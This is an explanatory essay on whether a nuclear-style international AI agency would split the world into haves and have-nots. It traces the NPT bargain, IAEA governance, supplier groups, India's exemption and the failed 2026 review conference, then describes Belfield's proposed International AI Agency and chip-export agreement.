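# Would a nuclear-style AI agency divide the world into haves and have-nots?

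## What does the nuclear nonproliferation bargain ask of each side?

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the main international agreement on who may have nuclear weapons. It opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force in 1970. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) counts 191 states as parties. Five of them, the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China, are nuclear-weapon states under the treaty and keep their weapons. The others renounce such weapons and let inspectors verify their compliance. In return they get a right to peaceful nuclear technology, help in acquiring it, and a promise of negotiations on disarmament. Diplomats call this exchange the grand bargain.

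Some people now want to govern advanced AI through institutions like the nuclear ones, and a common worry is that these would copy the nuclear division into haves and have-nots. But the nuclear system has more than one such division. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes and inspects nuclear technology. The NPT assigns states their legal status. Supplier groups, informal clubs of exporting countries that formed in the 1970s, set the terms for buying nuclear technology. Each ranks states by its own test, and India is the clearest example of a country that stands near the top of one while remaining outside another.

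### The offer of 1953

The offer of peaceful technology predates the treaty by fifteen years. The UN had set up an Atomic Energy Commission in 1946, and its members argued for six nearly fruitless years about how much access inspectors should have before the UN dissolved it (Mayhew, *A Long and Tiresome Journey*, 2026). On 8 December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower tried another approach in a speech to the UN General Assembly (Eisenhower Library, *Atoms for Peace*, 1953). He said that the United States had carried out 42 test explosions but had lost its monopoly, and that what several nations knew would reach others, "possibly all others."

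Eisenhower proposed that the governments "principally involved", including the Soviet Union, give some of their uranium and fissionable material to a new international agency. The agency would guard this stock and allocate it to agriculture, medicine and above all electricity for "the power-starved areas of the world." He thought the plan's great practical advantage was that governments could start on it without first agreeing on a system of worldwide inspection.

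Eisenhower's proposal already contained two parts of the later bargain. Poorer countries would receive technology, and the weapons powers would begin to shrink their arsenals, because the material would come out of military stockpiles. Eisenhower did not ask for the third part, that the receiving countries give up the bomb. The main sponsors of the NPT added that condition in 1968.

### The agency: who governs

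Eisenhower's agency, the IAEA, was founded on 29 July 1957. Its Statute directs it to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity, with special regard to "under-developed areas". It must also ensure, as far as it can, that its help does not serve any military purpose. The Statute alone does not forbid any state to build a bomb. Under its original scheme, inspectors check what the agency has supplied and anything else a state or group of states asks them to check.

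India, Israel and Pakistan have nuclear weapons and are not parties to the NPT, but they can belong to the IAEA because membership does not depend on the treaty. The agency's inspectors work in these countries under what the IAEA's *Safeguards agreements* calls item-specific agreements, which cover only particular facilities and materials.

The Statute formally bases the agency on the "sovereign equality" of all members, and each has one vote in the yearly General Conference. But members have unequal access to the 35-seat Board of Governors, which runs the agency between conferences, appoints its Director General with the Conference's approval and recommends its budget. The outgoing Board fills thirteen of the seats. It designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", and then the most advanced member in each region that the ten leave out. The General Conference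 elects the other twenty-two for two-year terms. Those elected in September 2025 included Niger, Togo, Peru and the Philippines (IAEA, 2025). An elected member must step down before it can stand again, while a designated member faces no such limit and in practice tends to stay.

The test for a designated seat on the IAEA Board measures nuclear industry and know-how, not weapons. Japan, Canada, Australia and India were among the designated members of the first Board, eleven years before the NPT. India has kept a designated seat ever since without joining the treaty.

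Governments worried about unequal status before the IAEA existed. Mayhew reviewed the records of the twelve-nation group that drafted the agency's Statute in 1956, along with the comments other governments sent in. Denmark feared "a new division of nations into groups of unequal status", and Burma feared a monopoly. India's delegate predicted that a few industrial countries would dominate the Board and create "in the atomic age a colonial situation as bad or worse" than any before it. Belgium, which then supplied much of the uranium, answered that without the producers "there would be no Agency", so they had a right to seats on the Board.

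Belgium had a point in 1956, because everyone expected a supply agency, and a supply agency needs suppliers. But the NPT later turned the IAEA into the body that inspects nearly every country in the world, and it is not obvious that the reason for letting technically advanced countries govern it still applied. The Philippines made roughly this argument in 1977, when its delegate said that the drafters could not have known how large the treaty's safeguards would grow. In the same dispute, the United States said that technical advancement and financial support should count alongside geography, and Bangladesh replied that the Americans "had discovered a new definition of equitable geographical distribution".

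African states fared worst in the early years. South Africa took the designated seat for Africa and the Middle East on the first Board. In 1961 the General Conference voted to add seats, partly to benefit that region, but at the same session it again elected no African country. At Britain's suggestion, Ghana and Tunisia joined the Board's meetings in 1962 as a stopgap, with every right except a vote. Some Board members called this "second-class membership".

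The balance between designated and elected members has improved since then, which critics do not always mention. The first Board had 23 members, thirteen designated and ten elected. All the net growth since has gone to elected members, who now hold 22 of the 35 seats. In 1999 the General Conference approved an enlargement to 43 seats, but it still has no legal force. One condition is that nine-tenths of those voting in the Board, and again in the Conference, agree on a list assigning every member state to a region. Some of the governments that Mayhew asked said that even the existence of a draft was too sensitive to discuss. Mayhew notes in a summary of the study that twelve members currently belong to no regional group and so cannot sit on the Board. The enlargement would not do much for equality, since it would raise the designated share from 37 to 42 percent.

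### The treaty: who may possess

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, defines a nuclear-weapon state in Article IX as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. A state's size, conduct and later nuclear achievements don't affect its status. India exploded a device in 1974, so it could join the treaty today only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, which would mean dismantling its arsenal.

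The parties could in principle move the date, but Article VIII makes that close to impossible. An amendment needs a majority of all parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party then sitting on the IAEA Board. This rule is the only place where inequality in the agency directly affects the treaty, because it gives any party with a Board seat, whether held for technical standing or by election, a veto over amendments.

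Under Article I, each nuclear-weapon state promises never to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever", and never to help a non-nuclear-weapon state make or acquire them. Under Article II, each non-nuclear-weapon state promises not to receive, make or otherwise acquire such weapons, or seek help in making them. The first promise is much less demanding, because the five nuclear-weapon states had little wish to share their weapons. Article I does not limit how many weapons they may build or stop them from helping one another build more.

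Article III obliges the non-nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards, meaning declarations, monitoring and inspections by the IAEA, on all the source and special fissionable material (roughly, uranium, thorium and plutonium) in all their peaceful nuclear activities. States that joined at the start had to open talks with the agency within 180 days, and the resulting agreement had to take effect within eighteen months after that. The five nuclear-weapon states have no duty to accept safeguards, but they have made what the IAEA calls voluntary offer agreements, under which each state lists the facilities it is willing to open and the agency chooses some of them to inspect. Article III also bars every party from selling nuclear material or specialized equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material comes under safeguards.

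In return, Article IV affirms the "inalienable right" of all parties to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination". Mayhew writes that many of the non-nuclear-weapon states insisted on this provision. All parties must also facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, and those able to do so must contribute to peaceful uses elsewhere, with due consideration for developing areas. The drafters named no supplier, quantity or deadline. They also made the right conditional on compliance with Articles I and II, and did not address technologies that can serve both reactors and weapons. A plant that enriches uranium for reactors can enrich it further for a bomb, and governments have argued ever since about whether the right extends to owning such a plant.

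Article V is nearly forgotten, but it is relevant to any plan to share a dangerous technology's benefits while withholding the technology. In the 1960s, engineers hoped to use nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes such as excavation. Under Article V, the five nuclear-weapon states would keep the devices, and the other parties would get the potential benefits through an international body. The charge would be as low as possible and exclude research costs.

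In one sentence, Article VI commits each of "the Parties", not only the five nuclear-weapon states, to pursue negotiations "in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date", on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty on general and complete disarmament. Whether the five have honored this promise is disputed. On the wording alone, it is a duty to negotiate with no deadline, inspector or penalty, whereas an earlier article gives the states without nuclear weapons 180 days to begin their talks.

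Non-nuclear-weapon states originally had one source of leverage. Article X guaranteed the treaty for only twenty-five years, after which a majority of the parties would decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for fixed periods. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely. That leaves a review conference every five years and the right to withdraw on three months' notice if a state judges that "extraordinary events" have jeopardized its supreme interests.

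Some governments disliked the terms from the beginning. When the UN General Assembly voted on the treaty text in June 1968, Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia opposed it. According to the roll call that the IAEA printed with the treaty, twenty-one countries abstained, including India, Brazil, Argentina and France. France qualified as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty but declined to join for more than twenty years.

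### The supplier groups: who may buy

Article III left exporters to decide which goods should trigger safeguards, and in 1971 some of them formed the Zangger Committee to draw up a list. Three years later India set off its explosion, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had sold it and heavy water from the United States. The committee's list covered equipment and materials but not the know-how for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium, and France, a major exporter, had not joined. Henry Kissinger, then the US Secretary of State, chose a "low visibility" meeting of the most advanced nuclear industrial states over a large public conference, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014).

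Seven governments founded what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, Canada, Japan and West Germany. The last three did not have nuclear weapons, so the group again divided insiders from outsiders differently than the treaty did. The French had worried in private about joining a "cartel" of nuclear "haves", and they joined only after Kissinger promised that the group would decide by consensus. Outsiders later made similar criticisms of the group.

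The group now has 48 participating governments. It is not based on a treaty, and its guidelines are not legally binding; each participant applies them through its own export licensing. To buy the most sensitive goods, a non-nuclear-weapon state must have IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear activities. Participants are also particularly cautious about exporting enrichment and reprocessing technology, even to buyers with such safeguards. In 1992, after Iraq pursued a secret weapons program while a party to the NPT, the group extended its controls to dual-use goods, which also have ordinary industrial uses.

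The Nuclear Suppliers Group argues on its website that its guidelines are not discriminatory. It says that participants must give the same assurances as everyone else when they import, that most of them are large importers, and that almost all refusals have concerned countries with nuclear programs outside safeguards. This is a fairly persuasive defense of how participants apply the rules, but it does not address the complaint about who writes them. South Africa is the only African government among the 48 participants, and there are no Arab, South Asian or Southeast Asian governments. A country that has kept every promise in the NPT may still face conditions of sale that it had no part in drafting, in addition to those in the treaty.

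The group can also relax its conditions, as it later did when it exempted India from the requirement of full safeguards. The National Security Archive says this exception "haunts the nonproliferation regime". India has a reserved seat on the Board and no recognized status under the treaty, but it may buy from a group formed in response to India's nuclear test.

### Frontier AI and the idea of a combined institution

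Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They can write, reason, produce software and increasingly carry out long tasks by themselves. A developer trains one by running enormous quantities of text and other data through tens of thousands of specialized chips, often for months. The computing power these chips provide is known as compute. The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones. The chips sit in data centers that can draw as much electricity as a city. A developer also needs billions of dollars and experienced researchers, who are scarce.

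Only a few organizations work at the frontier of AI, all of them companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead in the United States, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are among the leaders in China. Most governments have no frontier developer on their territory. But AI capabilities spread in ways that have no close nuclear parallel. Some developers, many of them Chinese, publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Others use distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which takes far less compute than developing the stronger model did.

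A combined institution would be a single international body responsible for nuclear, biological and AI risks. No such body exists. The IAEA covers nuclear energy, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectorate, and no international agency has the power to inspect AI developers or forbid them to do anything. The founders of a combined body would have to decide, for each field, who governs and who may possess or buy what. The precedents would conflict because the 1972 convention bans biological weapons for every party, while the NPT does not ban nuclear weapons for every party.

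## Has the nuclear bargain been kept?

Whether the NPT is a model or a warning for AI depends partly on how it has worked out for the countries that gave up the option of nuclear weapons. The weapons powers and the exporters promised them technology and disarmament talks. The countries that gave up the option also promised one another not to build the bomb, and that promise has been kept better than any other in the treaty.

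### Nine countries, not twenty-five

In early 1963 four countries had nuclear weapons. That February Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, gave President John F. Kennedy a secret study naming eight more that might acquire them by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel. McNamara thought many others could follow, because the cost of a bomb might fall by a factor of two to five. A month later Kennedy told reporters that a president in the 1970s might have to deal with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers.

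Nine states have nuclear weapons today: the five that the NPT recognizes as nuclear-weapon states, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. The UN counts 191 parties to the treaty, including North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003. Wan (2026) points out in *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference* that no country has left since. NTI, an American nuclear security nonprofit, credits the treaty and the institutions around it with preventing a world of 30 or 40 nuclear-armed states.

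McNamara's list was more accurate than this comparison suggests. Four of the eight countries did get the bomb. China exploded one in 1964, most analysts think Israel had its first by about 1967, India tested in 1974, and South Africa built six before dismantling them and joining the treaty in 1991. China and Israel had theirs before the NPT entered into force. So at most, the treaty led South Africa to disarm and prevented the spread of the bomb to Sweden, Australia, Japan, West Germany and any countries that would have followed them.

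Forecasts like this also dealt mostly with which countries could build a bomb. According to the National Security Archive, US analysts estimated in 1963 that a basic program making two bombs a year would cost no more than $180 million, a little under $1 billion in today's money, and from that they could work out which countries were able to build one. It was much harder to know which would want to, and a large gap between the forecast and the outcome may only mean that fewer governments wanted a bomb than officials in Washington feared.

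### What stopped the others

Sweden had decided against building nuclear weapons before the NPT opened for signature in July 1968. Its government had rejected the supreme commander's proposals to fund a weapons program, and in March 1967 a US intelligence report, *Swedish Decision to Cut Military Spending Causes Defense Review* (Denney, 1967), judged a Swedish bomb more remote than before.

West Germany and Japan had American protection. According to *The Bomb Wins Again* (Rauf, 2026), NATO governments still argued in the 2026 debates that Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands have no bombs of their own because the US guarantee covers them, and that removing it could lead some allies to build them. South Korea and Taiwan also relied on the United States, but both worked toward a weapon in the 1970s, and Washington pressed them to stop.

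Australia is better evidence for the treaty. John Gorton, its prime minister from 1968 to 1971, wanted to keep the option of building a bomb and signed the NPT reluctantly. A new government ratified it in 1973, which settled the question. Without a treaty to sign, Australian politicians could have left it undecided for years, as India's did.

This fits what Walt Rostow, then the State Department's chief planner, told the Johnson administration four years before the treaty. In *A Way of Thinking About Nuclear Proliferation* (Rostow, 1964), he wrote that a government's top leaders decide whether to build the bomb through a complicated political and military calculation, and that anyone who wanted to stop them would have to address the particular factors in each country. On this view, a treaty is one factor among several and rarely the largest.

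But the effects of the treaty and the pressure are hard to separate. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975, in the middle of its dispute with Washington. A government can press another more effectively when both have accepted the same standard, and more effectively still when there are inspectors. In 1992 the IAEA's inspectors found that North Korea's account of its plutonium did not match their samples. They could not stop North Korea from building a bomb, but the world learned of the problem fourteen years before the first test.

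The countries without weapons also got assurance about one another. If two rivals could each build a bomb, both may prefer that neither does, but neither can safely hold back without knowing what the other is doing. An agreement by both to forgo the bomb and accept inspections solves that problem, whether or not the United States and Russia disarm. Many governments evidently value this, because they have gone further than the NPT requires. Latin American states agreed on a nuclear-weapon-free zone in 1967, before the NPT existed, and states in Africa, Southeast Asia, Central Asia and the South Pacific later formed their own zones, each with the same ban for every member.

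Futter and Samuel (2023), in *Accommodating Nutopia*, doubt that this is what keeps most developing countries in the system. They study the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing states that grew out of the 1955 Bandung conference, and report that several scholars have independently ranked nonproliferation as the movement's least important reason for taking part. That ranking may correctly describe what these governments campaign for, but it is weaker evidence of what they would miss, since governments seldom campaign for something they already have.

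After China's nuclear test, President Lyndon Johnson appointed a Committee on Nuclear Proliferation, whose members concluded that other countries would probably not abstain from nuclear weapons indefinitely if the United States and the Soviet Union continued their arms race. The two continued it for another twenty years, but nearly all other countries have abstained so far.

### The promise to disarm

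The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has roughly 12,000 now. Defenders of the nuclear-weapon states can fairly call that disarmament. It is less clear that Article VI, the disarmament clause of the NPT, had much to do with it. The big cuts came when the Cold War ended, through agreements between Washington and Moscow and some unilateral decisions. It would be inconsistent to credit the NPT for those cuts while crediting Sweden itself for not building nuclear weapons.

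Wan writes that reductions have stagnated over the last decade, that all five nuclear-weapon states are modernizing their arsenals, and that some are enlarging them. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026. In *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, Kimball (2026) notes that the two largest arsenals are now without agreed limits for the first time since 1972, and argues that none of the five states can credibly claim to be complying with Article VI. Kimball runs the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for disarmament, but the facts he cites are not in dispute.

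Each of the five nuclear-weapon states says it is waiting for another to act. At the 2026 review conference, the United States said it had proposed arms control talks among all five. China replied that the Americans were trying to shift the duties of the country with the largest arsenal onto others. Russia offered to keep to New START's limits for one more year. Read generously, all of this might count as willingness to negotiate "in good faith". The International Court of Justice read the phrase more strictly in 1996, advising unanimously that states must also bring the negotiations to a conclusion.

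The countries without weapons had their best chance to insist on this in 1995, when they could have made each renewal of the treaty depend on progress. Instead they agreed without a vote to extend it indefinitely, as part of a package that gave them a stronger review process, a set of disarmament principles, and a resolution on the Middle East sponsored by the United States, Britain and Russia. Rauf, then on the Canadian delegation, says the resolution was essential to winning over the Arab states. It called on Israel to put its nuclear facilities under full IAEA safeguards, and on the region to work toward a zone free of nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. He writes that neither has happened in the 31 years since.

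In 2000 the five also gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals, and the treaty's parties agreed on thirteen practical steps. In 2010 the parties adopted a 64-point action plan (Gaillot 2026, *Is the NPT too big to fail?*). The have-nots could no longer withhold renewal of the treaty, so they could not make the five keep any of these promises.

The leverage that non-nuclear states gave up by agreeing to extend the treaty indefinitely is easy to overstate. Letting it lapse would have released their neighbors from their promises too, and a country that feared its neighbor's bomb more than Russia's would have been very unlikely to go through with it. Still, the threat could be useful without being fully credible. The United States worked hard in 1995 for an indefinite extension, which suggests that American officials saw some risk in having to ask again.

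South Africa's delegates now remind the five nuclear-weapon states that the treaty's extension did not give them the right to keep their weapons forever. The delegates have reason to worry, since the American delegation, according to Rauf, closed the 2026 conference by saying, "This is called the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, not the nuclear disarmament treaty."

### The promise of technology

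Futter and Samuel argue that for many developing countries the bargain that mattered was development in exchange for restraint, and that disarmament always looked less realistic. They call these governments' outlook "Nutopia", a term from the scholar Columba Peoples for the belief that nuclear weapons could ruin the world and nuclear energy could transform it. In their final communiqué, the Bandung delegates praised peaceful nuclear energy and asked for a fair share of seats in the planned IAEA, but did not mention nonproliferation. Nigeria and Mexico, along with Italy, proposed what became Article IV, the NPT's clause on peaceful technology.

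Non-aligned governments complain that exporters kept adding conditions after the deal. Supplier groups, tighter inspections and new nuclear security rules all came after the treaty, and these governments describe the result as technology denial. In 1979 the non-aligned leaders objected to the obstacles developed countries had put in the way of technology transfer, including financial conditions they considered incompatible with their sovereignty. In 2016 Indonesia, speaking for the Non-Aligned Movement, told the UN that nonproliferation policies should not undermine the right to import and export nuclear equipment for peaceful purposes. Non-aligned governments were skeptical even of proposals for a shared fuel supply.

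Futter and Samuel show that the grievance over export controls is old and consistent, but they do not measure how much trade the controls have prevented. Countries without nuclear weapons can still buy reactors. Russia built one for Iran and is building others in Egypt, Turkey and Bangladesh, and the United Arab Emirates bought four from South Korea. Lack of money and small electricity grids probably keep more countries from nuclear power than export controls do. Suppliers mainly refuse to sell the technology for enriching uranium and extracting plutonium, and the Emirates promised the United States not to do either.

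The dispute over Article IV is mostly about enrichment and reprocessing plants, and Iran has made itself the loudest defender of the right to own them. Olamide Samuel told PassBlue, a news site that covers the UN, that this stance gave Iran some credibility when the non-aligned states nominated it for a vice presidency of the 2026 conference (*Will the NPT Review End Successfully?*, 2026). The United States, Britain, Australia and the Emirates objected at once, arguing that Iran had violated its safeguards agreement. Exporters have good reasons to be careful about selling these plants, but a law-abiding country with no interest in a bomb must then rely on foreign suppliers for its fuel while others make their own.

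### India and "nuclear apartheid"

India rejected the bargain altogether. In 1954 it had called for an end to nuclear tests, and in 1965 for a nondiscriminatory nonproliferation treaty. It lost a border war with China in 1962, and China tested its first bomb two years later. India sought security guarantees from other powers but did not get them. In 1968 it declined to sign the NPT, which recognized China's bomb and would have ruled out India's.

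India called its 1974 nuclear test, which led to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a "peaceful" explosion. It kept its capability but did not test again until May 1998, when it set off five devices. Pakistan responded with its own tests that same month.

Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the Indian prime minister and soon afterward foreign minister, defended India's nuclear tests that autumn in an American magazine article, *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh, 1998). He first asked why deterrence should not work for India if it works for Western countries, which insist on keeping their weapons. And if nuclear weapons are a currency of power, he saw no reason for India to devalue its own.

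Singh's second argument was about timing. He wrote that India could leave its nuclear option unused as long as nobody had formally legitimized nuclear weapons, but the 1995 extension of the NPT had now legitimized them permanently. The 1996 test ban treaty made things worse, because it could not take effect until 44 countries had ratified it, including India, which had refused to join. Meanwhile, China was helping Pakistan's weapons program, which Singh considered a flagrant violation of the NPT, and faced no penalty.

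Singh used the word "apartheid" at the end of a passage about which countries nuclear weapons protect, whether the weapons are their own or an ally's. He counted the Americas, Europe, Russia, Japan, South Korea, Australasia and China as protected, and only Africa and southern Asia as unprotected. The inequality he described was therefore between people who live under a nuclear umbrella and people who do not, which is a sharper complaint than the familiar one about five countries having nuclear weapons. Germany and Japan, for example, are have-nots under the NPT, but Singh counted them among the protected.

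His remedy was either disarmament for everyone or equal security for everyone. India chose neither and instead joined the nuclear haves. In Himal Southasian's *India doomsday clock*, a critic of the tests dismissed the idea of an anti-imperialist bomb and argued that India had been safer in 1998 than ten years earlier because its relations with China, Bangladesh and Sri Lanka had improved. Arms Control Today's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* attributes the tests to a new consensus among Indian leaders about security and a widespread public desire for recognition.

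The threat from China and Pakistan probably explains why India wanted the option of a bomb, and the treaty's inequality probably explains why Indian leaders felt justified in refusing to give it up. Singh himself wrote that national security was the government's "lone touchstone", and the Chinese and Pakistani programs would have worried any Indian government under any treaty. Strobe Talbott, who negotiated with Singh for the United States after the tests, gives the treaty's rules more weight. In Brookings' *Engaging India* (2016), he describes the tests as the product of long-festering differences over those rules.

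India's exemption from the rules on nuclear trade is the most awkward part of the story for the treaty's defenders. In 2005 President George W. Bush, who wanted India as a partner, offered it civilian nuclear trade. American sales would have broken the rules of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so the group had to agree to an exception. In September 2008, after American lobbying and objections from Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, it exempted India from the requirement for full safeguards. India agreed to separate its civilian plants from its military ones, open the civilian ones to inspectors, and continue its halt on testing, but it accepted no cap on its weapons. In 2016 India applied to join the group, which decides by consensus, and China has led the opposition to admitting it.

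The waiver's supporters could say that it put more Indian reactors under inspection. But every non-nuclear-weapon state in the NPT had agreed to forgo the bomb in exchange for the same trade, and India got that trade while keeping its weapons. Pakistan asked for similar treatment and did not get it. Other governments could conclude that a large enough country with the right friends can hold out for better terms.

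### The ban treaty

Other have-nots protested by writing their own treaty. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 countries voted to adopt at the UN in 2017, bans nuclear weapons for all its members, with no privileged class. It took effect in 2021. Rauf counts 99 members, which probably includes countries that have signed but not yet ratified it. None of the nine nuclear-armed countries has joined.

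The campaign began with frustration over Article VI. From 2010 Norway and others steered the discussion toward what nuclear explosions do to people, and 127 states came to a conference on the subject in Oslo in 2013. Futter and Samuel distinguish three kinds of supporters. The first were neutral countries such as Austria and Ireland, which feared being caught in a war between their nuclear-armed neighbors. The second were places that had suffered from nuclear tests, such as Kazakhstan, Algeria and the Pacific islands. These two groups were too small to bring a treaty into force, let alone make it global. The third group, states from the Non-Aligned Movement, supplied the numbers needed.

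Non-aligned states insisted that the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons protect the same "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy as the NPT, and its preamble does. This baffled many campaigners, because reactors and bombs share so much technology. In 2022 one group, the Manhattan Project for a Nuclear-Free World, asked the parties to delete this passage. Futter and Samuel argue that without the passage, or with stricter inspections, many developing countries would have stayed away and the treaty would have struggled to reach the fifty ratifications it needed. Tanzania, Vietnam, South Africa, the Philippines and Algeria all brought up nuclear energy in their opening remarks at the negotiations.

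Their argument rests on a guess about what governments would have done, and speeches are weak evidence of that. It was also easy for the drafters to include the passage, because the same point was already in the NPT. Still, the passage shows that even the governments most opposed to nuclear weapons would not trade away a technology they hoped to use. Anyone who reads the ban treaty simply as a demand for equality would miss this.

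### Three failed conferences

The parties adopt the final document of each review conference by consensus, so one party can block it. They have failed to agree on a document three times in a row. In 2015 the United States blocked the text over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia alone refused to accept references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant.

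The 2026 NPT Review Conference opened on 27 April, two months after the United States and Israel had begun a new round of strikes on Iran. Do Hung Viet, the Vietnamese diplomat chairing it, circulated a draft early and kept cutting it, from thirteen pages to eight. By the last day one paragraph was still in brackets because it had not been agreed. It ended by saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". According to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026), the United States insisted on naming Iran. Iran refused, and objected that the drafters had dropped an earlier condemnation of the attacks on its safeguarded facilities. Viet saw that there was no consensus and withheld the draft on 22 May without a vote, so no country had to block it in public.

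Viet's final text had little left on disarmament. It called on the five only for "constructive dialogue" that "could facilitate future arms control discussions", although Article VI, written in 1968, obliges them to negotiate. According to the United Nations account of the last day, the cuts from the first draft included references to the urgency of disarmament, criticism of arsenal expansion, a successor to New START, and the principle that indefinite extension does not mean indefinite possession. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five, who agreed on little else, worked together to remove specific commitments. The other parties did keep support for the test ban treaty in the text despite American resistance.

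Many commentators blame this imbalance for the failures. The British think tank BASIC argues in *A Broken Bargain?* (2026) that it erodes the treaty's authority more than any single crisis does. Rauf calls Iran a proximate cause and not the real problem. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, puts more weight on the immediate disputes, arguing that each of the three conferences deadlocked over a single regional issue and that diplomats should stop letting such issues decide the outcome.

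The older conferences help decide between these views. In 1985 the superpowers' arsenals were near their peak and Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor four years earlier, yet the parties reached consensus because Washington and Moscow both wanted it. In 1990 the parties failed to agree because of disputes over disarmament and the stalled test ban, according to *NPT Review Conference 2026*, from the Indian defense institute MP-IDSA. So the have-nots' grievance can make a conference fail by itself, but a poor disarmament record doesn't always do so.

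Nothing suggests that the dispute over disarmament would have blocked the text in 2026. The New Agenda Coalition, a group of six countries including Brazil, Egypt and South Africa that presses for disarmament, complained that the nuclear-weapon states had shown little flexibility while many others had shown a good deal. Judging by that complaint, the coalition would probably have reluctantly accepted the text. The objections still unresolved in the last days concerned Iran, North Korea and Ukraine.

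Still, "regional" is slightly misleading for some of these disputes, because the parties were partly fighting over unequal status. The 2015 dispute was about Israel, which has nuclear weapons outside the treaty, and about a promise the Arab states had received in exchange for the 1995 extension. In 2026, two nuclear-armed countries had bombed inspected facilities in Iran, which has no nuclear weapons, and one of them then wanted the conference to single out Iran. Iran's own breaches were real, but many non-Western governments would not condemn them without mentioning the bombing. The 2022 failure fits this pattern least, since Russia was protecting its position in a war.

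The weak disarmament text did its damage in another way, by leaving the draft with few supporters. In *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, Elbahtimy (2026), who followed the final day in New York, describes widespread indifference among the treaty's traditional supporters. Had the draft contained something they badly wanted, they might have pushed harder for a compromise on Iran, or made it harder for Viet to withhold the draft.

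None of this has changed anyone's legal duties, as the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, pointed out when the conference closed. Elbahtimy considers this kind of reassurance misguided, because a treaty also depends on its members' willingness to put effort into it. The next conference is in 2031. Countries disappointed with the five are free to leave, but their neighbors could then do the same, and so far that risk has kept almost all of them in.

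## Which AI proposals borrow from the nuclear bargain?

The people who design AI institutions have copied different parts of the nuclear system. The IAEA writes safeguards, checks that states follow them and helps poorer members use the technology. Article III of the NPT makes nuclear exports depend on those safeguards. Article IX closes the list of nuclear-weapon states at five. Only Article IX creates a strict two-tier rule, one that lets some states hold what it forbids to all others, because no state can enter the upper tier by behaving well.

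Calls for an "IAEA for AI" multiplied in mid-2023. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, the Pope, and several academics, companies and governments backed the idea, but hardly anyone explained how the agency would work. Critics replied that governments did not agree on the danger, that AI is software and cannot be locked up like uranium, and that the IAEA had itself failed. The most detailed design since then is in Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024).

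### Belfield's agency

Belfield thinks the critics overlook how much AI development depends on physical infrastructure. Anyone can copy a finished model, but training one at the frontier takes enormous numbers of chips in buildings too large to hide. Like uranium enrichment, training depends on a scarce input that governments can count. Belfield estimates that the largest training run of 2030 could use tens of millions of top chips and five gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people uses.

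The comparison holds only while better models keep requiring more compute. Belfield admits that his proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms improved sharply or if developers learned to spread training over many sites. Distillation already weakens the link between compute and ability.

Countries would begin with their own laws. Companies would have to notify the government before any training run above a threshold, which Belfield put at 10^26 calculations, more than any run completed when he was writing. They would also have to assess the risks beforehand, protect the model from theft, open their data centers to audit and submit to independent tests before release. Smaller models would be exempt, and the threshold would rise over time so that it covered only a few companies. Belfield counted on a US executive order that made developers report large training runs, but President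 Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would align national rules, monitor compliance and spread the technology's benefits. He foresees five phases. National AI safety institutes would test the newest models, then pool their data and methods through a network that several governments had agreed to form. Governments would turn the results into common safeguards at the AI summits they have held since 2023. The agency would then check compliance, first by comparing companies' actions with their promises and later by monitoring chips remotely. Inspectors would enter data centers only in the last phase. Belfield expects this to take a long time, since the IAEA took thirteen years to settle its model agreement on inspections.

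The benefits Belfield mentions are training, computing infrastructure and joint projects for public purposes. He gives no amounts of his own but cites a French national commission that proposed a €500 million international fund and a "1% AI" scheme to pay for computing in developing countries.

He doubts that China would join the agency at first, because it is a rival of the United States and objects to American chip controls, and because the United States and its allies fear espionage. He thinks an agency of US allies is more likely. That would make it much narrower than its namesake, which included the Soviet Union from the start.

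### The Secure Chips Agreement

Few countries would accept inspections in exchange for training courses, so Belfield adds a second institution, the Secure Chips Agreement, which he calls an "NPT for AI". Its members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state the agency had not found compliant with its safeguards.

A state that wanted the chips would commit to the safeguards, regulate its developers accordingly and track the chips on its territory. Once it was certified, its companies could buy as many chips as they could afford and train frontier models with them. Without certification, they could not collect enough chips to train at the frontier. If a state was refused but later came into compliance, the members could reassess it.

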